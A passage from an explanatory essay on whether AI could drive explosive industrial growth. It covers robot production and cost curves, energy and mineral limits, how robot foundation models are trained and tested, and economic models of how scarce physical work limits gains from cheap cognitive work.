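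Robots are not the main constraint in the model. At emergency levels, their number passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. To get from about 70,000 recent humanoids to 20 million in four years, the number would have to double every six months. This is only slightly faster than shipments are growing now, but fast growth is much easier from 50,000 a year than from 5 million. Binder compares his figures with a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers might make 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly soared.

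In a simplified version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of American GDP into a fully automated sector each year, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. Investing 130 times as much saves only seven years because a sector that doubles every year or so makes up for a small start fairly quickly. Most governments would still consider seven years a significant delay when competing with a rival.

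A country's current industries would affect how quickly it got through the slow start. In the model, a shortage of machinery and metals holds the American economy back. China already has large industries in both, so it would probably have less reorganising to do.

### Experience curves

The discussion so far assumes that robots and factories stay as expensive as they are now. If experience makes them cheaper, growth should speed up. If a robot and everything needed to make it cost half as much, the same amount of work would produce twice as many robots, so the doubling time would also halve.

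Forethought collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The last column of the table adds how long a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, would take if the first doubling took a year.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | – | 10 years |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 2.0 to 7.5 years |
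| Energy | 2 to 10 | 3.3 to 7.5 years |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 3.3 to 7.5 years |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 3.3 to 5.8 years |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.9 years |
| Whole economy | 3 | 4.4 years |
| Robots | 1 | 2.0 years |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 1.0 year |

At the rate for the whole economy, the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 9.5, the third 7.6 and the fourth six. Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time would halve after one to five doublings. The figure for robots would put robots at the fast end of that range, but it comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not publish the underlying data. The figures for chips and the whole economy track research spending rather than the number of units made, so they fit the argument only if research grows as fast as production.

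Experience curves lower costs fastest for new products, because their cumulative output doubles quickly. If companies had made about 20,000 modern humanoids by the end of 2025, another 50,000 this year would amount to almost two doublings. If costs fell by 20% per doubling, as they have for solar panels, humanoids would become about a third cheaper in a single year. Companies have made ordinary factory arms for decades, so at today's growth rate cumulative output may take most of a decade to double. That difference favours China, which makes most humanoids, provided that factory owners eventually want them.

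A cheaper robot doesn't make steel or electricity cheaper, and some of the industries that supply such inputs have little room to improve. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* reports that the most efficient iron and aluminium producers already use no more than about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and that decades of engineering have hardly changed this. Cheaper energy or equipment could still lower their costs. But growth depends on the whole chain of suppliers, so the industries that improve slowly would hold it back more as the others sped up.

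Davidson and Hadshar also extend the curves to the point where sunlight would limit the number of robots. If 5% of the solar energy reaching Earth powered robots that used as little energy as people, the planet could support about 100 trillion of them, a billion times as many as the humanoids that had been produced when they wrote. The doubling time would by then be a few days at the slow end of the range and less than a second at the fast end. The second figure is not credible, because moving a part across a factory takes longer than that, and this is a good reason not to trust the curves over so many doublings.

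### Energy, minerals, permits and consumption

Energy is the most serious physical limit. A power source can't multiply faster than it produces the energy needed to build more of itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that with today's technology, an economy could double in about seven months on fossil fuels or about 17 months on solar power, assuming emergency levels of production and no spending on facilities for human workers. Building batteries for the night would slow the solar economy considerably more. So the fastest doubling times require either emitting much more carbon dioxide or making much better solar panels.

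Binder designs such panels with help from an AI model. They would be very thin and last about a year instead of 25, since in an economy growing this fast each generation would soon be a small part of the total. In about ten days, the panels would generate as much energy as it takes to make them, their storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines. Even after allowing for factories and delays, a doubling every few weeks would be possible if energy were the only limit. The design uses a type of solar cell that no company yet makes at scale, so it is a better guide to the physical limits than to the first decade of growth.

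Minerals would run short much later than many people expect. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment means mining about as much again, some 800 million tonnes. Known reserves, the deposits miners can profitably work today, hold about 980 million tonnes. Beyond that, miners would have to use poorer ore, and for an economy five times as large they would need about twice as much equipment per tonne of copper. But mining is only about 1% of American output, and aluminium could replace copper in many cables and motors. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, from 0.79.

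Oil is different because most of it is burned. Building a second economy of today's size with current methods would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain. Growing the economy fivefold would therefore require electric vehicles and other substitutes. Some rare-earth elements could also become scarce, but that would matter more for who controls the supply than for total world growth.

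A reader of the same post suggested that the most advanced chips could be the real bottleneck, because the industry is complex and its plants take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small fraction of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could compensate for long delays by building more plants. He acknowledged that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that the problem might not show up in the tables because chips are counted within a larger sector. The objection is strong, because memory is already scarce enough to push prices up sharply, and more spending has not been able to fix the shortage within a year.

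In the model, permits and other rules have the same effect as construction delays. When everything else favours growth, utilities double in 2.4 years with no delay, 4.1 years with an average delay of six months and 5.6 years with a delay of one year, so each extra six months adds about a year and a half to the doubling time. The model also gives new mines the same construction delay as factories, although mines often take many years to win approval. Binder argues that a country or state that blocked automation would lose the factories to a more permissive neighbour. That is a reason to doubt that rules could stop growth everywhere, but it also means they could strongly affect where growth happens.

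Lack of demand, the last objection, may not stop this growth. People can't use twice as many cars every year, but the growth consists mostly of factories and power stations, which their owners may want in order to outproduce a competitor or arm against a rival. Consumption would still slow growth. If people consumed half of everything the economy produced, the doubling time would rise from one year to 20 months, and living standards would double every 20 months as well. If they consumed 80%, the first doubling of electricity would take almost six years, even without construction delays. Governments can influence the share consumed through taxes and public investment. If two equal economies could each grow by 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be producing about twice as much as the second after two years.

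## Can better AI models make robots capable?

The case for putting models first assumes that a good enough general model could run robots. If robots instead need separate models trained on data from physical work, a country could have the best chatbots for years and still have no robot that can wire a fuse box.

### From remote work to machinery

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs include designing machines and animating films, and he thinks doing all of them would take real-time control, spatial reasoning, a sense of how objects move and the ability to keep learning. An AI with those skills would lack only the physical parts of a robot, such as motors and grippers.

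Binder thinks the motors and grippers are already good enough, because machines do skilled work when people control them. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated by remote control. Sophisticated hands don't seem essential. Some amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are pairs of rigid fingers worked by a cable, and Binder considers today's robot hands better than those. Factories could also mount tools directly on a robot's arm, so it wouldn't need to grip them.

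The argument is almost true by definition if remote jobs include driving a forklift from another building. But then an AI that could write software, keep accounts and design gearboxes would still not meet Binder's standard if it couldn't drive the forklift. Most remote work doesn't need quick reactions. An animator can spend a day on a few seconds of film and redo them the next day, whereas a robot gets one chance to catch a falling glass. So an AI that gets better at office work may not get better at running machines.

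Binder's evidence about hardware is better, but it has gaps. A split hook has no touch sensors, but its user can feel the tension in the cable and usually has another hand. Companies used remote manipulators mainly where people couldn't go, as he acknowledges, so these machines didn't have to be as fast or cheap as a factory worker. VerWey is less optimistic. He says batteries, motors and sensors improve far more slowly than software, and that robots which handle boxes well fail badly with soft, stretchy materials.

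Recent experience favours Binder. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who designed a set of "Olympic" challenges for robots says he wildly underestimated what cameras and simple grippers could do. He had expected robots to need force sensors to turn a key or spread peanut butter. Robots from the American startup Physical Intelligence did both without them after training on more demonstrations. Some manufacturers still consider better hardware essential. Li (2026), in *Chinese robotics firms race to roll out components and data systems*, reports for China's state-run Global Times that robots need more sensitive touch and more precise 3D vision, though the companies in the article sell that equipment.

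### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained this observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to people even though they are extremely complicated. Abstract reasoning is a recent skill that people find hard.

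The pattern has lasted. AI systems now write original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics. But when Rivière and Denain reviewed robotics for Epoch AI in February 2026, the closest any robot had come to assembling IKEA furniture was holding planks in place while a person screwed them together. Computers have become much better at perception since the 1980s, so the remaining difficulty is mostly in handling objects.

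One possible reason is that movement needs bigger models. The American robotics company Generalist trained models of several sizes for *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025). A model with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with six and seven billion kept improving. Researchers had seen language models stall this way only at around ten million parameters, and Generalist connects the difference to Moravec's paradox. But seven billion parameters is small for a modern AI model, so size can't be the main obstacle now.

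A shortage of data is more serious. Language models learned from text that was already on the internet, but nobody had a reason to record the exact movements of loading a dishwasher. The largest openly available dataset of robots doing tasks contains 3,500 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That is less than two years of one person's full-time work.

### How a robot foundation model works

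Many robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, which take in images and an instruction and produce movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes the one that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. It has about five billion parameters. Roughly four billion of them started out as Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model already trained to relate images to words. The researchers added a smaller network, the action expert, to generate movements.

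Suppose someone asks the robot to put the food from the microwave on the table.

1. Cameras on the robot's front and wrists supply images from the past few seconds, and sensors supply the positions of its joints.
2. A planning model chooses the next small step, such as opening the microwave.
3. An image generator makes a picture of how the scene should look after that step. The picture can show details that the instruction leaves out, such as where to hold the door.
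4. The main model combines all this information. Its action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 successive positions for the joints, which is about one second of movement.
5. A simple controller drives the motors towards each position in turn. After 15 or 25 positions, the robot switches to a new set based on newer images.

The last two steps repeat two or three times a second, so the robot can correct itself if the door sticks. The model learns by imitation. It is trained to predict what the robot did next from what the cameras recorded.

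A general model can be the starting point for a robot model, as Gemma was, or it can act as the planner. The American company Figure has connected its humanoids to OpenAI's models to help them track their progress through a task, according to Rivière and Denain, and Elon Musk has said that his company's Grok model will coordinate Tesla's Optimus. A planner can be slow, because it only has to choose a new step every few seconds.

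Neither way clearly requires a frontier model. Gemma 3 is small and open-weight, and Generalist trained *GEN-1* from scratch on records of physical work. Since GEN-1 is one of the best robot models, a lead in general models doesn't automatically bring a lead in robot models.

### Where the data comes from

Companies collect training data in several ways, and each method gives up something.

| Source | What companies record | Main advantage | Main weakness |
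|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A person steering a robot through the task | The movements suit the robot exactly | Slow and expensive, and the operator often can't feel what the robot touches |
| Wearable devices | People working with sensors or handheld grippers | Cheap, at normal human speed | Human bodies differ from robots |
| Video of people | Work filmed by a camera on the head | Very cheap and varied | No direct record of forces or motor commands |
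| Simulation | A virtual robot practising | Years of practice in a few hours | Poor at friction, cloth and delicate contact |
| Deployed robots | Robots doing paid work | The data is a by-product | The robots have to be useful first |

Simulation has largely solved walking. Understanding AI reports that almost every humanoid maker teaches its robots to walk by trial and error in a simulator. The American startup Skild gave a model the equivalent of 1,000 years of practice, and it could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half. This also explains why many robots can dance but few can do factory work.

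Trial and error works badly for handling objects, because a virtual robot that moves at random may never hit a nail with a hammer, and so have no success to learn from. In a 2017 experiment, researchers gave a simulated robot points for partial progress, such as picking up the hammer. It needed 50 hours of training and still held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours, with better technique. More recently, the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of practice in 94,200 simulated settings. The resulting model could make a real robot put an apple on a plate, but the researchers did not try cloth or tight-fitting parts.

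Many companies have therefore turned to recording people. In May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film the cleaners' work and sell the footage to robotics companies. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video, which is over eight times the roughly 117,000 hours a 20-year-old has been awake. The model still can't do what a 20-year-old can, which suggests that the problem is partly how little models learn from each hour, though a child also touches things and sees the results.

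A country without many robots can still buy a lot of robot training data, so China's lead in robot numbers matters less for collecting it, although China can buy data too. Generalist trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of physical work recorded in thousands of homes, warehouses and other workplaces. By April 2026, it had more than 500,000 hours for GEN-1, all from devices that people wore. At $20 an hour, wages for 500,000 hours would total $10 million, which is at most a hundredth of what Physical Intelligence was trying to raise in October (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

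Generalist also found that more data improves its models predictably. It trained models on different amounts of general data, then trained each of them further on 16 groups of tasks. Prediction error, meaning the gap between the model's next movement and the recorded one, followed a power law:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^α

Here *L* is the error, *D* is the amount of general data, and *D*c and α are constants that depend on the task. If α were 0.3, halving the error would take about ten times as much data, but if it were 0.1, it would take about 1,000 times as much. Halving the error doesn't necessarily halve the number of failures, because a slightly wrong movement may be harmless when a robot wipes a table but cause a failure when it inserts a plug.

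In tests on real robots, more general data also raised success rates when the model had only 5.6 hours of data on the tasks themselves. The best results, up to 99%, required more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

The variety of robot data matters as well as the quantity. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their data, the model did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth. They also found a way to train on poor work, including robots' failed attempts, by labelling recordings for speed, quality and mistakes. They then asked the finished model for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality recordings could make a model trained without these labels worse, while the model trained with them kept improving. Data from deployed robots is therefore more valuable, because companies can use the failures too.

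### Epoch AI's review

Rivière and Denain graded the best autonomous robot they could find for each of 14 tasks, whatever its shape. They looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which is the ability to handle new objects and places without much retraining.

| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pick items of varying weight and fragility | In commercial use | Amazon's Vulcan works at close to human speed; roboticists put reliability in such warehouses above 99% |
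| Navigate underwater | In commercial use | A $45,000 vehicle inspects sites down to 300 metres |
| Carry a person through a building | Pilot | Autonomous wheelchairs use the lifts at Narita Airport |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Wheeled robots and drones serve small areas of a few cities |
| Sort packages | Works in the lab | Figure's humanoid was about 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of human speed |
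| Fold basic laundry | Works in the lab | Physical Intelligence's success rate was 95% for T-shirts and shorts, and 75% for harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Works in the lab | A robot managed in unfamiliar homes, though often not at the first try |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Severe limits | A robot inserted rigid plugs every time, but took 27 seconds for each |
| Insert small objects such as keys | Severe limits | Robots were three to five times slower than people and did not show they could handle new locks |
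| Water plants | Severe limits | A robot spilled water on the floor and leaves |
| Clean a kitchen | Severe limits | Robots could do parts of the job, such as loading large dishes |
| Take out the trash | Severe limits | No robot had removed a bag from an indoor bin or closed it |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Robots could grill meat that people had prepared, but none had made pasta or a salad |
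| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positioned planks of one type |

Autonomous robots have been most successful where small errors do no harm. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course, but it can't pick up a glass if its gripper is 10 centimetres off. Warehouse picking also works well because the company can design the building around the robot. A construction site changes every day, so a robot there would have to adapt.

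Transfer to new tasks and places is the main bottleneck, according to the review, because most demonstrations showed robots that had trained for a particular task in a particular place. Speed is less of a problem. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can make up some of the difference by working longer hours. A robot working 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does slightly less than one person in an eight-hour shift, and at a tenth of human speed it does a quarter as much as the person.

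Foundation models seemed to be helping. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models each trained on a single task, in 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks. But the robots in commercial use were mostly doing simpler jobs, which purpose-built systems already did well. The Chinese battery maker CATL had a more demanding use for its humanoids, which it said were attaching flexible cables to battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed.

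### Results since February

Robot models improved quickly over the rest of the year, and parts of the review are already out of date. Generalist reported success rates for three tasks. Each model had about an hour of robot data per task.

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
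| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 had never controlled a robot before that hour of training, so it learned to control the robot and do the task at the same time. It folded a box in about 12 seconds, almost three times as fast as earlier models. But Generalist chose the tasks, and it says others it tried did not reach 99%.

At that speed, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time fails about once every 20 minutes. If a person needs a minute to fix each failure, one person could look after at most 20 robots. That could be good enough for packing boxes, but not for a production line where one failure stops everything. An ordinary machine can fold identical boxes faster and more reliably, but a factory could switch GEN-1 to another product after an hour of new demonstrations instead of buying another machine.

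Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August, describes a model that needs even less retraining. The model watches one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds and then tries the task. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of demonstrations and ten small updates to its parameters, its average rose to 83%. After training to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it also improvised by using a banana as a brush and by lifting the block with a dustpan.

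Longer jobs are much harder. If a job has five steps and the robot can't recover from a mistake, an 83% success rate per step means it finishes the job only 39% of the time. At 59% per step it finishes 7% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 95% of the time.

Physical Intelligence has made progress on transfer. Ai and colleagues tested its π0.7 model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, and it followed most instructions. They also had it fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. The model had learned to fold laundry only on smaller, lighter robots, and the larger arms needed a different grip. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who were also trying the task on the large arms for the first time.

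If skills generally transfer between robots this well, companies could collect data on cheap, light machines and use it to run heavy ones. They could also combine data from many kinds of robot, which would make China's scattered data more useful.

Robots still need a person to teach them long, unfamiliar tasks. A robot running π0.7 couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could follow spoken instructions for each step. The researchers then used those instructions to train a planner, and the robot did about as well without a person instructing it. This kind of teaching should be easier for an ordinary worker because it doesn't require steering the robot.

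Companies are now trying these models in real jobs. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies train its models on their own data and run them over the internet. One customer uses a model to run a wheel loader in Utah with nobody in the cab. Another, Almond, spent four days training its robot to smooth the edges of parts that go into the same kind of robot. But customers still have to record demonstrations, train a model, see where it fails and repeat the process for each task. Dina reports that Physical Intelligence had no revenue yet while it was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion.

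Developers also report better results than robots get in broader tests. According to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), Stanford's AI Index put the failure rate for household tasks at roughly 88%. Both kinds of result may be right, because robots can be excellent at a few tasks and still fail most of those on a longer list. Forecasts of full automation depend on robots handling something closer to the longer list.

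### What general models can already do

The most direct test of Binder's argument is to put a general model in charge of a robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of Anthropic's tests with its own models and several competitors'. The models tried to control robots by moving the joints directly, by writing control programs, and by supervising a ready-made robot model.

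AI models mostly failed when they had to control movement directly. In a simulated kitchen, the best model completed 5.5% of robotic-arm tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, and several completed none. No model got a humanoid to stand up. The models were also far too slow to control a legged robot in real time, which requires about 83 commands a second. They could produce only one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while waiting for each command.

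Difficulty judging distance was a large part of the problem. When the researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview a tool for measuring the distance to an object, its success rate on ten of the kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%. More time to reason made little difference to most models. This result is evidence against the idea that intelligence alone will make up for poor physical skills, but the gain from a simple measuring tool suggests that some of the gaps are easy to fill.

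General models did much better as supervisors. A robot model proposed each movement, and the general model could accept, change or replace it. On familiar tasks, this still worked worse than the robot model alone, because the supervisor sometimes overruled good decisions. But on three new tasks that the robot model couldn't do at all, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts. Robots need this kind of help to transfer their skills to new tasks, although three tasks are a small sample.

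Models had more trouble keeping track of a robot's position. With a ready-made walking program, they could steer a four-legged robot to a table across the room, but none could steer it around a loop of office corridors because they missed turnings or proceeded as if the robot had turned when it hadn't. Newer models did better overall, and the average score across the tests rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these results probably understate what the best models can do now.

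China's experience also suggests that controlling robots is harder than building them. Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, but experts at a conference in Shanghai in July said the industry did not have enough data or a good "brain", Chen (2026) reports in *China's robot firms' lament*. Investors are trying to fix this. Chinese companies working on AI for robots raised 93.5 billion yuan ($14.1 billion) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times. American companies lead in some advanced robot AI, according to the same story. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's leading developers of general models, are also starting to work on AI for robots, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*.

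General models can already supply much of what a robot needs to know before it moves. They can interpret a request, recognise the objects, choose the next step and sometimes notice that a robot model is about to make a mistake. They don't yet supply a reliable sense of where the robot is, or the precise movement and quick reactions that robots get mostly from smaller models trained on physical work or in simulation. Binder may still be right about a future AI that can do every remote job, but today's models can do much remote work without being able to control a robot arm.

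A lead in general models could still help indirectly, because an AI doesn't have to react quickly to build a system that does. In Anthropic's tests, models designed and trained small control programs for legged robots. Given four hours and a graphics chip, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview produced the best programs, though none of the programs could make the humanoid stand up. If models become good at this kind of research, they could build better simulators and work out which data to collect next. The country with the best general models could then improve its robot models faster, but it would still need people or robots to collect the data and test the results on real machines.

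## Which tasks limit output once thinking is cheap?

AI models may learn to do most office work and research years before robots can do most physical jobs. The economy would then have far more thinking available, but the same number of workers and machines. How much more it could produce would depend on how well extra thinking can make up for scarce physical work.

### One formula for both kinds of work

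Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let *Y* be an economy's output, *C* the amount of cognitive work and *P* the amount of physical work, including the work machines do:

*Y* = [*aC*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−*a*)*P*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight *a* (between 0 and 1) sets how important cognitive work is, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula requires dividing by zero, so economists use the value it approaches, *C*^*a* × *P*^(1−*a*).

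Suppose cognitive work *C* and physical work *P* both start at 1 and have equal weight, so output is also 1. If the elasticity σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2/(1/*C* + 1/*P*). A hundredfold increase in cognitive work raises output to 2/(0.01 + 1), or 1.98, and no further increase in cognitive work could raise it past 2. If physical work then doubles, output rises to 2/(0.01 + 0.5), or 3.92. If σ were 1, the hundredfold increase in cognitive work alone would have raised output tenfold, because output would rise with the square root of cognitive work.

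| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the cognitive work | Output if physical work then doubles | Limit without more physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 2.69 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 3.92 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4.46 | 7.78 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 14.1 | None |
| 2 | 30.3 | 32.6 | None |

Physical capacity becomes more valuable as cognitive work becomes abundant. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubling physical work adds 0.33 to output at the start, but 1.94 once cognitive work has grown a hundredfold. The gain grows even more at an elasticity of 1, from 0.41 to 4.1, so the effect doesn't depend on a low elasticity.

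The elasticity matters more for deciding what to expand next. At 0.5, another doubling of cognitive work would add only about 0.01, so doubling physical work would be worth nearly 200 times as much. At 1, doubling either would add the same amount. At 2, where thinking replaces physical work quite easily, doubling cognitive work would add about 12 times as much as doubling physical work. So if the elasticity is below 1, a country with excellent AI and few factories would gain more from doubling its factories than its AI. It would still have to compare the costs, since doubling its factories would cost far more than doubling its use of AI.

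*P* measures useful physical work done, not the number of machines. If AI designs a machine that does twice as much as the old one, *P* doubles for that job without a second machine. This is probably the best reply for people who put models first, because it means thinking can raise output even when it can't replace physical work.

### Where the idea of weak links comes from

In 1967 William Baumol described this problem, which economists call the cost disease. Industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, including many services, take up more of it. As food became cheaper, people spent less of their income on it and more on services like teaching and nursing.

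*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies Baumol's idea to AI. It models output as a combination of many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so any task can be a weak link. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

In one of their simulations, machines take over a fixed share of the remaining human tasks every year. Machines end up doing nearly everything, yet growth settles at a steady, ordinary rate and the owners of the machines receive only about a third of all income. This happens because the tasks machines do become cheap and take up a smaller share of spending, so most of the money goes to the few tasks that still need people.

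Aghion and colleagues also consider an AI that improves itself until its intelligence has no limit. Its direct effect on production might be modest, because production also takes physical work. But if it can keep finding ways to make physical work more productive, output explodes too. They doubt that it could do this for every task, because natural laws limit some of them. Power plants, for example, have improved only modestly since the Second World War, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can become. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster over the same period, but economic growth has not accelerated.

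The result depends heavily on the elasticity. If it is exactly 1, Aghion and colleagues show that growth can explode even when machines do only half of the tasks in production and research, provided new ideas raise output strongly enough. If it is below 1, growth can explode only if machines take over every task.

A low elasticity also makes an economy easier to damage. In the example with a hundredfold increase in cognitive work, losing half of the physical work cuts output by half if the elasticity is 0.5, but by only about 5% if it is 2. Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward the dangers of misuse, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

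### What free cognitive work would add

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the argument. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, making all of it free would raise GDP by only about 2%.

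For cognitive work as a whole, they start from the two-thirds of GDP that workers earn and assume that half of it pays for tasks a remote worker could do. How much output would rise if the tasks behind that third of GDP became free depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured. The gain would be about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 (they give 18%), 50% at 0.5 and 238% at 0.75.

These estimates assume that displaced office workers stay idle. If they all took physical jobs and doubled the amount of human physical labour, while machines and buildings stayed the same, the gain would rise from 50% to 100% at an elasticity of 0.5, and from 19% to 48% at 0.3. This probably overstates the gain, because many office workers would be less productive in physical jobs. But it suggests that much of the benefit of automating cognitive work could come from the people it frees for other work.

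Jones and Tonetti then use history to estimate how quickly automation removes weak links. They find that since 1950, machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even though existing machines would have kept improving.

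The measurements behind this are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one over the decades, an approach they call "heroic" measurement. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the gap falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

In one simulation, machines keep improving at their historical rate, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In a second, machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes in the second simulation become infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. Infinite income can't be a literal forecast, but the result shows that a low elasticity doesn't rule out explosive growth once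 machines can do everything.

Growth in the fast simulation starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the rate in the slow one, so the American economy does not seem to be on the fast path yet. Both simulations also apply a single rate of improvement to all machines. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling 5-fold to 13-fold a year, far faster than even the fast simulation assumes, while many kinds of physical equipment improve more slowly. An average rate for AI and physical equipment could be badly wrong if the machines that improve slowly do the essential work.

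*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously they take weak links. The timing of automation also matters. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, partly because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough.

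### Evidence on the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. They support this figure with studies of the related question of how easily firms can replace workers with machines and buildings. A review of many such studies by Gechert and colleagues favours 0.3, while more recent estimates are higher, at around 0.4 to 0.5 (Young) and 0.5 to 0.7 (Oberfield and Raval). Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures, because a firm that can't find workers can also automate another task, and these estimates include that substitution.

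These estimates distinguish workers from capital, so they are only a rough guide to cognitive and physical work. A roofer's labour is mostly physical, and software is capital that does cognitive work.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use nearly the same two-part formula as the example above, with one sector for physical production and another for intelligence. They conclude that the benefits of extra intelligence level off, because it can at best help people and machines use their full physical capacity. For example, a better controller can reduce waste on a car production line, but the line still has a top speed. Their elasticity also comes from other research, in this case a study of workers and capital in manufacturing.

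They offer other evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns. Even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, computers and communications technology added no more than about one percentage point to annual growth. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, and a survey of Americans in late 2024 implied savings of 1.4% across the whole workforce. But the chatbot studies looked at people using early tools for parts of their jobs, so they can't show what happens when an AI does the whole job. The small savings may only mean that those tools weren't very good.

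Computers' share of income gives a more direct clue. If people could easily replace other inputs with computing, they should spend a growing share of their money on it as it gets cheaper. In the United States, computers' share of business income rose to 4.3% around 2000 and then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. Jones and Tonetti see this as a sign that the elasticity is below 1. The recent boom in data centres could reverse the trend, but that wouldn't necessarily mean the elasticity was higher, because machines' share of income also rises when they take over new tasks, as Aghion and colleagues explain.

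All of this evidence comes from gradual changes, while the example at the start involves a hundredfold increase. The formula assumes that the elasticity stays the same over that range, which may not be true. The elasticity is probably also higher over long periods. A factory may need a fixed number of welders this year, but with ten years and excellent engineers, its owner could design a product that needs much less welding.

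The evidence favours a figure between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first few years after thinking becomes cheap. The evidence is much weaker for later decades, when people and AI systems will have had time to redesign products and factories.

### If physical work takes longer to automate

Some economists assume that AI will remove the limits on both kinds of work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, imagines an economy in which AI can do any job if it has enough compute. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which output needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people may value but growth doesn't depend on. Producing energy might be bottleneck work, and arts and crafts might be supplementary. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too, and output then grows at the same rate as compute.

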